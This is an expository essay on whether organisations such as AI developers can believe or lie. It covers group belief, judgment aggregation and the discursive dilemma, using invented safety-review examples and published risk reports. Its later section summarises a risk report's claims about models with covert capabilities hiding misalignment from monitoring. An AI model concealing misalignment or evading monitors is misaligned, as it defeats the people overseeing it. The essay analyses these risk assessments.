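# Attributing Beliefs and Deception to Organisations Such as AI Developers

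## What it means to say that a company believes or lies

People routinely attribute states of mind to organisations. A newspaper reports that a government intends to raise taxes, an investor asks what a bank knew about its loans, and a campaigner accuses an oil company of lying. Some philosophers study what it means for a group to believe or know something, a field called collective epistemology. Lawyers face the same question whenever a corporation is accused of breaking a law against knowingly making false statements.

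The problem now also arises for companies that build advanced AI systems, because they issue official statements about how dangerous their own products are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI developer in October 2025, judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

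Suppose a developer tells a regulator in a letter that its model's risk is low, but many of the developer's staff think otherwise. The company may have lied, but it may instead have changed its mind since sending the letter, or its staff may only disagree with one another. Whether it lied depends on facts that are not in the letter, and on what "believe" and "lie" mean when applied to a company.

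### An invented example

Ten people at an AI developer are responsible for signing off on the safety of a new model. All ten sign, though privately three think the risk is low and seven think it is not. The board of directors adopts "the risk is low" as the company's position, and a spokesperson sends that sentence to the regulator. Meanwhile, the company handles the model as if the risk were high. Only a small team may use it, nobody may connect it to the internet, and security staff log every session.

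The evidence about what this company believes conflicts. The signatures and the board's resolution support "low", but the private opinions of the seven and, apparently, the company's conduct count against it. Philosophers disagree about which evidence settles the matter. Some base a group's belief on its members' beliefs, some on a shared commitment, and some on what the organisation does.

A company's precautions are weaker evidence of its beliefs than they may seem. A homeowner who thinks a fire unlikely still buys a smoke alarm, and a company may lock down a model whose risk it sincerely rates as low because the rare bad outcome would be so harmful. Outsiders can misread a decision not to release a model in the same way. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans in August 2026 to release an internal system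 that it called Model 2. The company said that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, and its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, so the decision was not clear evidence of alarm.

The seven signatories' private opinion, "not low", might mean that they think the danger is grave or middling, or only that they lack the evidence to call it low. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, shows why this matters with the sentence "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil". Pettigrew would call the sentence true if 70% of Russians thought so and the rest had no opinion, but false if the other 30% thought Rasputin good. Pettigrew tentatively suggests that what counts may be the share of believers minus the share of disbelievers. Counting the ten signatories this way, the claim "the risk is low" scores three if the seven are undecided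 and minus four if they reject it. In the example they reject it, because each of them believes that the sentence sent to the regulator is false.

### Two readings of "the company believes"

On the simplest reading, saying that a company believes something is shorthand for saying that its people believe it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical" and held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls beliefs in this sense aggregate attitudes. An observer can compile them for any set of people, including people who have never met, as a pollster does when reporting what teenagers like.

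Even as shorthand, the phrase doesn't specify whose views it summarises. As Pettigrew points out, "Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is about the Russian population, whereas "Russia believed Germany's demands would be mild", said of the 1917 peace talks at Brest-Litovsk, is about a handful of diplomats. With a company, the phrase could be about all the employees, the safety staff, the directors or the chief executive, among others. Many writers count only the operative members, whom Boyd, in *Would We Lie To You?*, a review of the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups*, describes as the members with decision-making authority over the subject in question. The ten signatories plainly qualify. It is less clear whether the directors do, and the answer can change whether most operative members believe the official sentence. If the board has nine members who all sincerely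 think the risk is low, then twelve of nineteen operative members believe the sentence when the board is counted, compared with three of ten when it isn't.

The share of members who must agree before a belief can be attributed to a group also depends on how the listener may act on the claim. Pettigrew imagines a nurse who is 70% confident that a patient is well enough for surgery. One can tell a curious friend that the nurse believes the patient is well enough, but it would be wrong to tell the surgeon the same, because the surgeon may operate on the strength of it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release is in the surgeon's position, so telling the regulator that "our safety team believes the risk is low" requires more agreement within the team than saying it over lunch.

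On the other reading, the sentence describes the organisation. List calls such beliefs corporate attitudes and argues that they presuppose a group agent, an organisation that forms its own beliefs and aims and acts on them. Pettigrew thinks some of them require only a set of rules that determine what counts as the body's view. Pettigrew's example of a highly organised case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It has procedures for gathering evidence, passing it through committees and adopting a considered position, and "the IPCC believes" can describe that position regardless of how many climate scientists hold it.

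For the ten-person company, "the company believes the risk is low" is false as a summary of what the signatories believe but true as a report of what the board adopted under the company's rules. If a journalist uses the sentence in one sense and a reader takes it in the other, the reader will misunderstand the journalist, though neither has made a mistake of fact.

### Believing, accepting and stating

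What the board did may not count as believing. *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, by Margaret Gilbert and Daniel Pilchman, sets out the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. For Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. People can decide to accept a claim, but few can make themselves believe one because it would be convenient.

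Cohen concluded that organisations typically accept things rather than believe them, since they have no feelings. If that is right, a company itself cannot lie, because lying requires a belief, and the charge "the company lied" has to be about what particular people thought. Gilbert and Pilchman argue that Cohen based the definition of belief on individual human beings, and that nobody should assume in advance that it applies to groups. In the case of the ten-person company, the board certainly accepted "the risk is low", and a critic who says that the company believed the opposite has to find that belief somewhere other than in the resolution.

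The letter to the regulator is an assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that whoever asserts a claim explicitly presents it as true and commits to its truth. A company can do this through an agent. According to Jeff Dunn's review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey holds that one can authorise somebody else to speak on one's behalf but not to believe on one's behalf. So the company's words may come from a spokesperson who has no opinion about the model, but the belief that would make those words honest or dishonest has to come from elsewhere.

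No definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. Under this definition, the prisoner has still lied. A company that sincerely calls a dangerous model safe has made an error, possibly a culpable one, but has not lied.

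A speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. The encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out their date the night before. Similarly, a developer could accurately write that its model passed every safety test, but omit that the testers had skipped the hardest ones. On the traditional definition, neither misleading with true statements nor staying silent is lying, though some writers would count withholding any information in order to deceive as lying.

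A speaker may also not care whether a statement is true. In *On Bullshit* (1988), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for such speech. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it, whereas Frankfurt's holiday orator, praising the nation's founders, wants only to seem patriotic. If a communications office put "the risk is low" in the letter because regulators expect the phrase, and nobody asked whether it was true, the letter would be bullshit in this sense. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, as *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma 2025) recounts, and it is arguably worse for a regulator to receive, since it carries no information about the model in either direction.

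### Four situations that look alike

The ten-person example leaves open what the directors knew and when, so at least four quite different histories could have led to the same letter to the regulator.

*The leaders know the statement is false.* The directors have heard from the seven and agree with them, but adopt "the risk is low" anyway because a frank answer would delay the release. In *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), Lackey describes a case of this type, which she calls slightly fictionalised. The directors of a tobacco company all accept the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the financial stakes, they jointly adopt the opposite as the company's official position and advertise it. Lackey thinks it is natural to say that the company is lying, and few readers will disagree. To establish this, though, an outsider needs evidence of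 what the directors thought, such as minutes or messages, and not just the opinions of the seven.

*The leaders never heard the dissent.* The directors see ten signatures and no objections, and they believe what they tell the regulator. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-known case of bad news not reaching the people in charge. Engineers at Thiokol, a contractor, opposed launching in cold weather, and the company at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its management then reversed the advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who decided to launch knew neither of the first recommendation nor of the engineers' continuing opposition, though some historians think the commission made the story too simple. In the ten-person case, the seven who signed a judgement they thought wrong may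 be the most to blame. But the board may be to blame too, depending on why it heard nothing. Pettigrew describes a host who is pouring a drink when a message arrives warning that one bottle in the fridge contains white spirit. The host does not open the message to learn which bottle, and so does not know that the drink is harmful, but is still to blame. A board that has arranged for dissent not to reach it is in much the same position.

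*Informed people disagree.* Here the directors listen to all ten, question them, and side with the three. Siding with the minority does not make them insincere, and the three may be right. Such disagreement seems common at AI developers. In November 2026 Axios reported on staff worries about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report as saying that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Some apparent disagreements are not real, because one can fear where the industry is heading and still agree that a particular model poses little risk today. Coxon, who warned of a catastrophe by the end of the decade, did not think that Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Even a sincere board can mislead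 if its letter implies a consensus that does not exist. One way to avoid this is to release a report together with an internal review and an independent one, as Anthropic did with its 2025 report.

*The statement was sincere but is now out of date.* All ten thought the risk was low when they signed. A month later, new test results changed the minds of seven of them, but the letter is still on the regulator's file. The letter was honest, because lying depends on what the speaker believes when making the statement. The company may still owe the regulator a correction, and if it repeats the old sentence after the new results have reached the directors, that is a new statement and must be judged separately. Delays like this are inherent in the work. For example, the assessment that Bowman and colleagues published at the end of October 2025 covered the models that Anthropic had deployed as of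 that summer.

### Blame, penalties and reliance

What a company believes matters most obviously when assigning blame. In *When do groups know*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey gives the example of the oil company BP: if BP lied when it said the dispersants used on its oil spill were safe, it must have believed they were unsafe. Without an account of what a company believes, the accusation has no definite meaning, and it is unclear who should answer it. Directors who knowingly approve a false letter deserve a different response from a spokesperson who repeats it in good faith, or from a company whose reporting lines failed to pass on a warning.

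Penalties often depend on a company's state of mind. Fraud law requires scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness, so proving that a risk was high is not enough to prove fraud. But a company cannot necessarily escape liability by keeping its directors ignorant. Pettigrew argues that corporations can be liable for badly designed ways of gathering and passing on information, whether the design is accidental or deliberate.

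Someone deciding how far to rely on an official statement has to consider more than its sincerity. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. This criticism concerns the evidence, and people can sincerely believe something on inadequate evidence. A regulator therefore learns something from finding out that the seven dissented even if nobody lied, because seven of the ten people closest to the tests interpreted them differently from the board.

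Pettigrew proposes that we stop using phrases like "the company believes" wherever listeners are likely to misunderstand them, and explain what we mean at greater length instead. A regulator could follow this advice by asking the developer who assessed the risk and when, how many of the assessors disagreed, and whether the directors knew.

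## How a company can reach a view that none of its staff holds

A company can ask the right experts, count every answer fairly, and still issue a statement that most of them think is false, even if nobody has lied. This happens because of how the company combines their answers. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of judgment aggregation, or how to turn several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments for the group.

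### Three reviewers and two conditions

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla review a new model for an AI developer. Under the company's policy, releasing the model is safe if and only if its dangerous capabilities fall below a threshold the company set in advance and its safeguards against misuse work. The reviewers judge as follows.

| | Capability below threshold? | Safeguards work? | Safe to release? |
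|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of them has reasoned badly. Ben and Carla each think a different condition fails, so each concludes that the release is unsafe. Yet the group accepts each condition by two to one and rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin.

Under a conclusion-based procedure, the company asks each reviewer for a final verdict, goes with the majority, and tells the regulator that the release is unsafe. Under a premise-based procedure, the reviewers vote on each condition and the company draws the conclusion that follows, so the same opinions lead it to tell the regulator that the release is safe.

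List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, trace the problem to work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges. A court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two of three judges may think the contract valid, and two may think the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract, while only one thinks both and so would find the defendant liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from several premises to a conclusion, such as a promotions committee or a political party.

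The ten signatories at the invented company could have faced this problem. Suppose three of them think both conditions hold, four think only the capability condition holds, and three think only the safeguards condition holds. The capability condition passes by seven to three and the safeguards condition by six to four, so the board could adopt "the risk is low" after a fair count, even though seven of the ten reject that conclusion. This might explain why all ten signed, if they took a signature to certify that the company had followed its procedure and not that they agreed with the result.

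### Three conditions and unanimous disagreement

The company can contradict every one of its reviewers if the policy adds a third condition, that nobody outside the company can steal the model, and each reviewer doubts a different condition.

| | Capability below threshold? | Safeguards work? | Secure against theft? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
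| Carla | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every condition passes by two to one, so under a premise-based procedure the company reports "safe", although all three reviewers think the release is unsafe. In a similarly structured example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the guard is effective and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three workers reject the purchase.

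This result requires at least three conditions. If everyone rejects the conclusion, each reviewer must reject at least one condition. With only two conditions, at least half the reviewers must reject the same one, so that condition has no majority. With more conditions, the majorities can be large. If eight reviewers each reject a different one of eight conditions, every condition passes by seven to one, but nobody agrees with the conclusion.

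Whether the company in this position lies when it says "safe" depends on which account of group belief is correct. On Pettit's account, as Pettigrew paraphrases it, a group believes a conclusion if a majority of its operative members believe each premise and they all know that the conclusion is true exactly when all the premises are. The company then believes its statement, so it does not lie. Lackey objects with the example of a tobacco company whose three directors all think smoking is unsafe, one because he thinks it causes emphysema, another lung cancer and the third heart disease. For each disease, the other two directors think smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey thinks the company lies if it announces that smoking is safe.

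Pettigrew suspects that the history of the real tobacco industry affects our reaction to this example, and replaces the directors with the scientific committee of a public health organisation. The change makes bad faith seem less likely, but everyone who took part in the decision still thinks the announcement false, which is what troubles most people about the case. Much depends on what the reviewers do once they see the votes. Ana might learn that Ben and Carla have good evidence about the model's capabilities, and change her mind. If instead Ana is the only one who ran the capability tests, the other two ought to defer to her, and the majority vote has overridden the best evidence the company had.

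### Why a different voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that no rule within a very broad class avoids the problem, including rules that require a two-thirds majority or let small minorities veto a claim. They assume that each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, the person affirms either it or its denial), consistent (the person never affirms both) and deductively closed (the person affirms whatever follows from the claims they affirm). They then ask whether any rule can turn such judgments into a group view with the same three properties while meeting three further conditions.

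*Universal domain* requires the rule to work for every possible combination of well-ordered individual opinions. *Anonymity* requires it to give the same result if members swap opinions, so that nobody's vote has special weight. *Systematicity* requires it to treat all claims alike, so that if the same people support two claims, the group must affirm both or neither. The theorem is that no rule can do all of this for any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and the denial of that combined claim.

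The first table contains nearly the whole proof. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of a claim's supporters matters, and that claims with the same number of supporters must be treated alike. Two reviewers affirm that capability is below the threshold, two affirm that the safeguards work, and two, Ben and Carla, affirm that the conditions do not both hold. The company must therefore affirm all three claims or none.

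If the company affirms all three, it contradicts itself. If it affirms none, it has not affirmed that the conditions do not all hold, so completeness requires it to affirm that they do. That implies capability is below the threshold, which the company has declined to affirm, so this option fails too.

The argument extends to larger odd numbers of reviewers by adding people in pairs, one who agrees with everything and one who agrees with nothing. Each pair gives each of the three claims one more supporter, so the counts stay equal. With an even number, exactly half may think that both conditions hold and half that they do not. The company must then affirm both views or neither, and both options break a requirement. The argument does not depend on majorities, so the result also covers unanimity and two-thirds rules. List and Pettit compare it with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting,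 which is about combining people's rankings of options.

The theorem shows that each rule fails for some pattern of opinion, but many patterns are harmless. Majority voting stays consistent in an odd-numbered group if the members can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who affirm it are all at one end. The group then holds the views of the person in the middle. Reviewers who differ only in how cautious they are can be lined up this way, because a more cautious reviewer rejects everything a less cautious one rejects, and perhaps more. Ana, Ben and Carla cannot, because Ben and Carla worry about different things. A team of specialists with separate concerns is therefore more likely to face the dilemma than a team of generalists who differ only in how cautious they are.

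### The ways out and what they cost

No rule satisfies every requirement, so a group that wants coherent views has to give up at least one requirement. A premise-based procedure gives up the equal treatment of claims, because the group votes on the conditions and then deduces the conclusion from them. This helps a company that must explain itself, since it can always give reasons that each have majority support among its reviewers. However, most or all of those reviewers may reject the conclusion.

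The company must also decide which claims to treat as premises, and List and Pettit point out that nothing about the claims themselves settles this. In the second table, suppose the company merges the safeguards and the protection against theft into one condition, "outsiders cannot misuse the model". Only Ana accepts it, so it fails by two to one, and the company's verdict on the release changes from safe to unsafe although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever drafts the list of questions may therefore have more influence on the company's official view than anyone who answers them.

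A conclusion-based procedure avoids contradicting the majority on the question that matters most, but it can leave the company with no reasons for its verdict. If the regulator asks Ana, Ben and Carla's employer which condition failed, the employer would have to admit that a majority thinks each one is met. The company could supply a reason by overruling the majority on one condition, but then somebody has to choose which.

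The two procedures also make different kinds of error. Suppose three reviewers judge two conditions independently, each with an 80% chance of being right on each condition. When both conditions hold, the company correctly reports "safe" about 80% of the time with a premise-based procedure and about 70% of the time with a conclusion-based one. When exactly one condition fails, it wrongly reports "safe" about 9% of the time with the first procedure and about 7% with the second. On these assumptions, a company that fears releasing a dangerous model much more than delaying a safe one has some reason to vote on the conclusion, though the difference is small.

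Another way out is to drop anonymity and let certain people decide. List and Pettit observe that this happens implicitly in many corporations, where the directors have the authority to keep the company's positions coherent unless the shareholders revolt. If the company adopts one person's judgments, its judgments will be as consistent as that person's, but it loses whatever everyone else knows.

Many organisations would find it more natural to give each condition to the people who know most about it. This protects expert knowledge from an uninformed majority, as in the case where only Ana ran the tests, but it can still produce strange results. In the first table, suppose Ben decides about capability and Carla decides about safeguards. Each says yes, so the company reports that the release is safe, but both think it is unsafe because each rejects the condition the other decided. If they trusted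 each other's expertise, both would accept that the release is safe. If they don't accept this, the company should find out why before it writes to the regulator.

A group can also talk until its members' opinions converge on a harmless pattern, which amounts to giving up universal domain. This is the most appealing solution when it works, but List and Pettit doubt that deliberation reliably brings people together. Even when it does, an outsider may struggle to tell whether the reviewers persuaded one another or some of them just gave in.

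Finally, the company can leave some questions open and affirm only the claims that everyone, or a very large majority, accepts. List proved that voting on each claim stays consistent if the required share is more than (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of claims, counting a claim and its denial as one. For eight conditions and a conclusion, k is nine, so more than eight ninths must agree, which in a group of ten means at least nine people.

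Under that rule the company will often have no position. List and Pettit warn that a group that needed so much agreement would usually be unable to act, and would be in "a state of suspended animation". This is less of a drawback in a safety review, because the company can make "do not release" the default and report truthfully that its reviewers did not agree. Even under this rule, the company may affirm a conclusion that only two of ten reviewers believe, if nine of the ten affirm each of eight conditions and the company also commits itself to whatever follows from those conditions.

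List and Pettit set aside the two remaining options, tolerating contradictions and refusing to draw the consequences of one's own views. A company that did either could hardly use its views to guide its actions.

### From consistency to group agency

A committee that meets once can sometimes avoid this problem by luck, but a lasting organisation cannot count on that, because its old statements constrain its new ones. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises bear on the decision, even if a different majority supported each. Similarly, an AI developer may tell a regulator in spring that its model is below the capability threshold and in summer that its safeguards work. Those statements bear on its answer when the regulator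 asks in autumn whether the release is safe.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that group agents exist. An organisation that makes plans and contracts has to keep its views consistent over time, or others cannot rely on it and it cannot carry out its own plans. Majority voting on each question as it comes up does not guarantee consistency, so the organisation must be prepared to take a view on some question that its members' views on that question do not support. Its views are therefore not determined, question by question, by those of its members.

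Two companies with premise-based procedures illustrate the last step. At the first, Ana, Ben and Carla make the judgements shown in the first table. At the second, Ana again affirms both conditions, but Ben and Carla reject both. In both companies, Ana thinks the release is safe and the other two think it is not. But the first company concludes that it is safe, and the second that it is unsafe. Someone who knew only whether each reviewer thought the release was safe could not work out either company's view.

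List and Pettit hold that a company's views still depend on its people. What the members think on all the connected questions, together with how the organisation combines their judgments, determines the organisation's views. They call this holistic supervenience. But they claim that one can't replace "the company believes the release is safe" with a statement about how many members believe that same thing.

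The order of the questions can matter too. Suppose the company votes on each question in turn unless its earlier answers already settle it. If it takes up capability, then safeguards, then release, Ana, Ben and Carla's votes produce "yes" to the first two questions, so the company must answer "safe" to the third. If the regulator asks about the release first, the company answers "unsafe". It then votes that capability is below the threshold, and has to conclude that the safeguards do not work, although two of its three reviewers think they do. An organisation can instead revise its earlier answers. *Group Agency* describes a procedure in which members take a provisional vote, check the result against the group's existing commitments and, if they conflict, discuss which to abandon.

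A sceptic can reply that these views are the output of a procedure, and that a procedure is not a mind. The sceptic is right that a gap between the members' views and the result does not show that there is a group agent. A spreadsheet could count the votes on each condition and apply the rule, and its results would be consistent and would sometimes contradict every voter. Similarly, a candidate can win the US electoral college with fewer popular votes than an opponent, and nobody concludes that the electoral college has opinions.

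The argument in *Group Agency* needs more than a gap between the company's conclusion and its staff's views. For List and Pettit, an agent represents how things are, has aims, and acts on its representations to achieve those aims. A panel that votes once and then dissolves does not qualify. A company comes closer if it plans around its conclusion that the release is safe, notices when new test results conflict with it, and then either withdraws the conclusion or explains the results. The functional account treats this use of conclusions as the decisive evidence. If everyone carries on as though the procedure had never produced "safe", there is little reason to call that result the company's belief.

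The sceptic can also use Cohen's distinction to reply that the company may have accepted that the release is safe without believing it, since its reviewers have adopted as a working position something that each of them may think false. Pettigrew's discussion contains part of an answer, since acceptance is voluntary and the outcome of a premise-based procedure is not. Once the questions are fixed, the company cannot change its conclusion without changing what its members believe about the premises. But the example of the merged conditions shows that it can also change its conclusion by redrafting the questions. A result has a better claim to be the company's belief if the company settled its questions and its rule before knowing how the reviewers would answer.

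### Risk reports built from many claims

Yes-or-no votes also leave out how sure people are, and small doubts add up when an argument has several premises. Pettigrew shows this with the public health committee. Because so much is at stake, its three members believe that smoking does not cause a given disease only if they are more than 95% sure. Misleading evidence has made each of them 99% sure about two of the diseases and 93% sure about the third, and each member is less sure about a different disease. None of them is sure enough to believe that smoking is safe. On average, they are 97% sure about each disease. If the three risks are independent, the chance that smoking causes none of the diseases is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, which is below the 95% threshold. Yet a majority believes each premise, so on Pettit's account the committee believes that smoking is safe. Pettigrew concludes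 that the account cannot be right as it stands, because it ignores how confident the members are.

With more claims, the same arithmetic gives a lower probability. If a conclusion requires eight independent claims all to be true, and a reviewer is 90% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 43% sure of the conclusion, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would have to be nearly 99% sure of every claim. If the reviewer is 90% sure of each claim but the claims are not independent, the probability of the conclusion could be anywhere from 20%, if no two claims are ever false together, to 90%, if they are all true or all false together.

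AI developers do write risk assessments from numbered claims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a report on 14 August 2026 that raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, outlined below.

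| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
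| 6 | Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The company has considered the right threats |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the section divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each type as a product of several factors. Some claims are about whether a problem exists, and others are about whether safeguards would catch it, so it would be a mistake to multiply the eight confidences together as if the section were a simple conjunction. For unknown pervasive misalignment, a catastrophe requires both that Claim 3 is wrong and that the safeguards in Claim 6 fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of the first and, if it happens, a 40% chance of the second. The chance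 that both fail is then 4%, whereas treating the two claims as premises that must both hold would give the conclusion only a 54% chance of being true.

Claim 3 combines its four subclaims differently. It describes the problem as "very unlikely", while their headings say only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". That can be reasonable if each subclaim is a separate line of evidence for the same thing, just as several mediocre witnesses who agree can be more convincing than any one of them. The LessWrong post describes one of the four as weak on its own but says the case makes sense when they are taken together.

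By contrast, part of Claim 5 depends on four steps all being true: a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. This calculation doesn't assume the steps are independent, because each figure already takes the earlier steps into account.

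Claim 1 matters most because several later claims depend on it. According to the post, they rely on a lack of evidence of misalignment as a sign that there is little of it, which makes sense only if models cannot hide it. If Claim 1 were false, the evidence for Claims 2, 3 and 4 would be much weaker, and the monitoring in Claim 5 could miss the misalignment it is meant to catch. Layers of defence that share a weakness protect much less than the 4% calculation suggests.

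Because of this structure, a specialist who doubts Claim 6 can still believe that the overall risk is low, since Claim 3 may be enough, whereas a specialist who doubts Claim 1 has reason to doubt nearly everything. Counting the staff who doubt each claim would therefore not show how many believe the overall rating, so a regulator would have to ask about the rating as well. The report's text does not show this number either. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report, which is enough to judge whether the rating follows from the claims but not how many people at Anthropic believe it.

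## Building a group's belief from its members

A voting rule determines what a company announces, but not whether the company believes it. Several philosophers explain a company's belief in terms of its members. Quinton counted what the members privately think, Gilbert looked for something they undertake together, and Lackey considers both their beliefs and their reasons. The choice among these accounts matters most when a company announces something its own directors think is false, because on some accounts the announcement is sincere.

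### Counting the believers

On the simple summative account, a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Quinton's example was that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws if and only if all or most industrial workers are. Gilbert and Pilchman note that Cohen held a similar view, but that he allowed the beliefs of most of a nation's official representatives to count instead of the population's.

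Gilbert argued against this view in *Modelling collective belief* (1987), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells several of her counterexamples. In one, every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody says so for fear of how colleagues and students would react. It would be odd to say that the department believes this. A complex summative account handles the case by also requiring common knowledge in the group that most members hold the belief. Members have common knowledge of something when they all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on.

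Gilbert replies with the example of a company that happens to appoint the same people to two committees, one to write a dress code and one to assess the phone system. All the members think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all know that the others think so. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, but the phone committee has no view on the matter.

A summative account can handle this example if it counts only operative members, since serving on the phone committee gives members no say over clothing. Shokri puts a similar restriction on what the members must believe. On Shokri's account, a group believes a claim if and only if a sufficient majority of its members believe that the claim holds given considerations that belong to the group, and also believe that most of the group thinks so.

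Gilbert's best objection is that no way of counting members' private opinions explains what they are entitled to demand of one another. Once a team has settled its view, a member who flatly contradicts it in a meeting can expect a rebuke, and the others are entitled to give one. If the members merely happened to agree, none of them would owe it to the rest to keep saying so.

### Committing as a body

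On Gilbert's own account, the members of a population collectively believe a claim if and only if they have a joint commitment to believe it as a body. Gilbert and Pilchman explain that people become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all together. Someone who privately decides to go to the shop can change their mind alone, but no party to a joint commitment can cancel it without the others, unless the parties have some special understanding. Each party owes the others conduct that fits the commitment.

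To believe something as a body is to act together, as far as possible, as a single believer would. This mostly governs what members say. A member who disagrees may say "Personally, I doubt it", but may not simply deny the claim when speaking as a member. It can also govern other conduct. For example, people who collectively believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke because of that commitment.

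On this view, nobody in the group has to hold the belief privately. One person may go along because the meeting has dragged on, and another to please somebody powerful. In her essay for Oxford University Press, Lackey gives an example that seems to favour the view, though she later rejects it. A philosophy department jointly agrees that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant to its graduate programme. Privately, every member thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. Yet the department says she is the best, defends the choice to administrators and works hard to recruit her. The easiest explanation is that the department believes she is the best.

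A large company fits Gilbert's definition badly, because a worker on the assembly line never expresses readiness to commit to the company's views. Gilbert suggests that the directors hold the belief in the core sense, and that a convention makes their belief count as the company's. Tuomela's *Group beliefs* (1992) instead includes members' positions in the group in its definition. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a group believes a claim, in the relevant social and normative circumstances, if and only if it has operative members who meet the following conditions.

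1. Acting in their positions and using the authority that the group's rules give them, they jointly accept the claim as the group's view, and because of this they ought to go on accepting it.
2. They mutually believe that they have done so.
3. As a result, informed members without such a role tend to accept the claim tacitly when acting as members, or at least ought to.
4. The group as a whole mutually believes that this is so.

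Tuomela uses "acceptance" much as Cohen did, so a director may personally think it wrong to dismiss 10,000 employees, yet accept the dismissals as the company's position and carry them out. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen objects that the definition is circular, because "the group's view" in the first condition seems to be another name for the group's belief. Tuomela replies that he is stating when sentences about group beliefs are true, not analysing the concept. That defence seems fair, but it leaves open whether what he describes should be called "belief".

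### The argument from group lies

Lackey argues that a group can jointly accept a claim without believing it. Her example is a tobacco company whose directors believe that smoking is dangerous but jointly adopt, and advertise, the opposite. She argues that the company is lying, and whatever else a group lie requires, the group must state something it believes to be false. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and so would not be lying.

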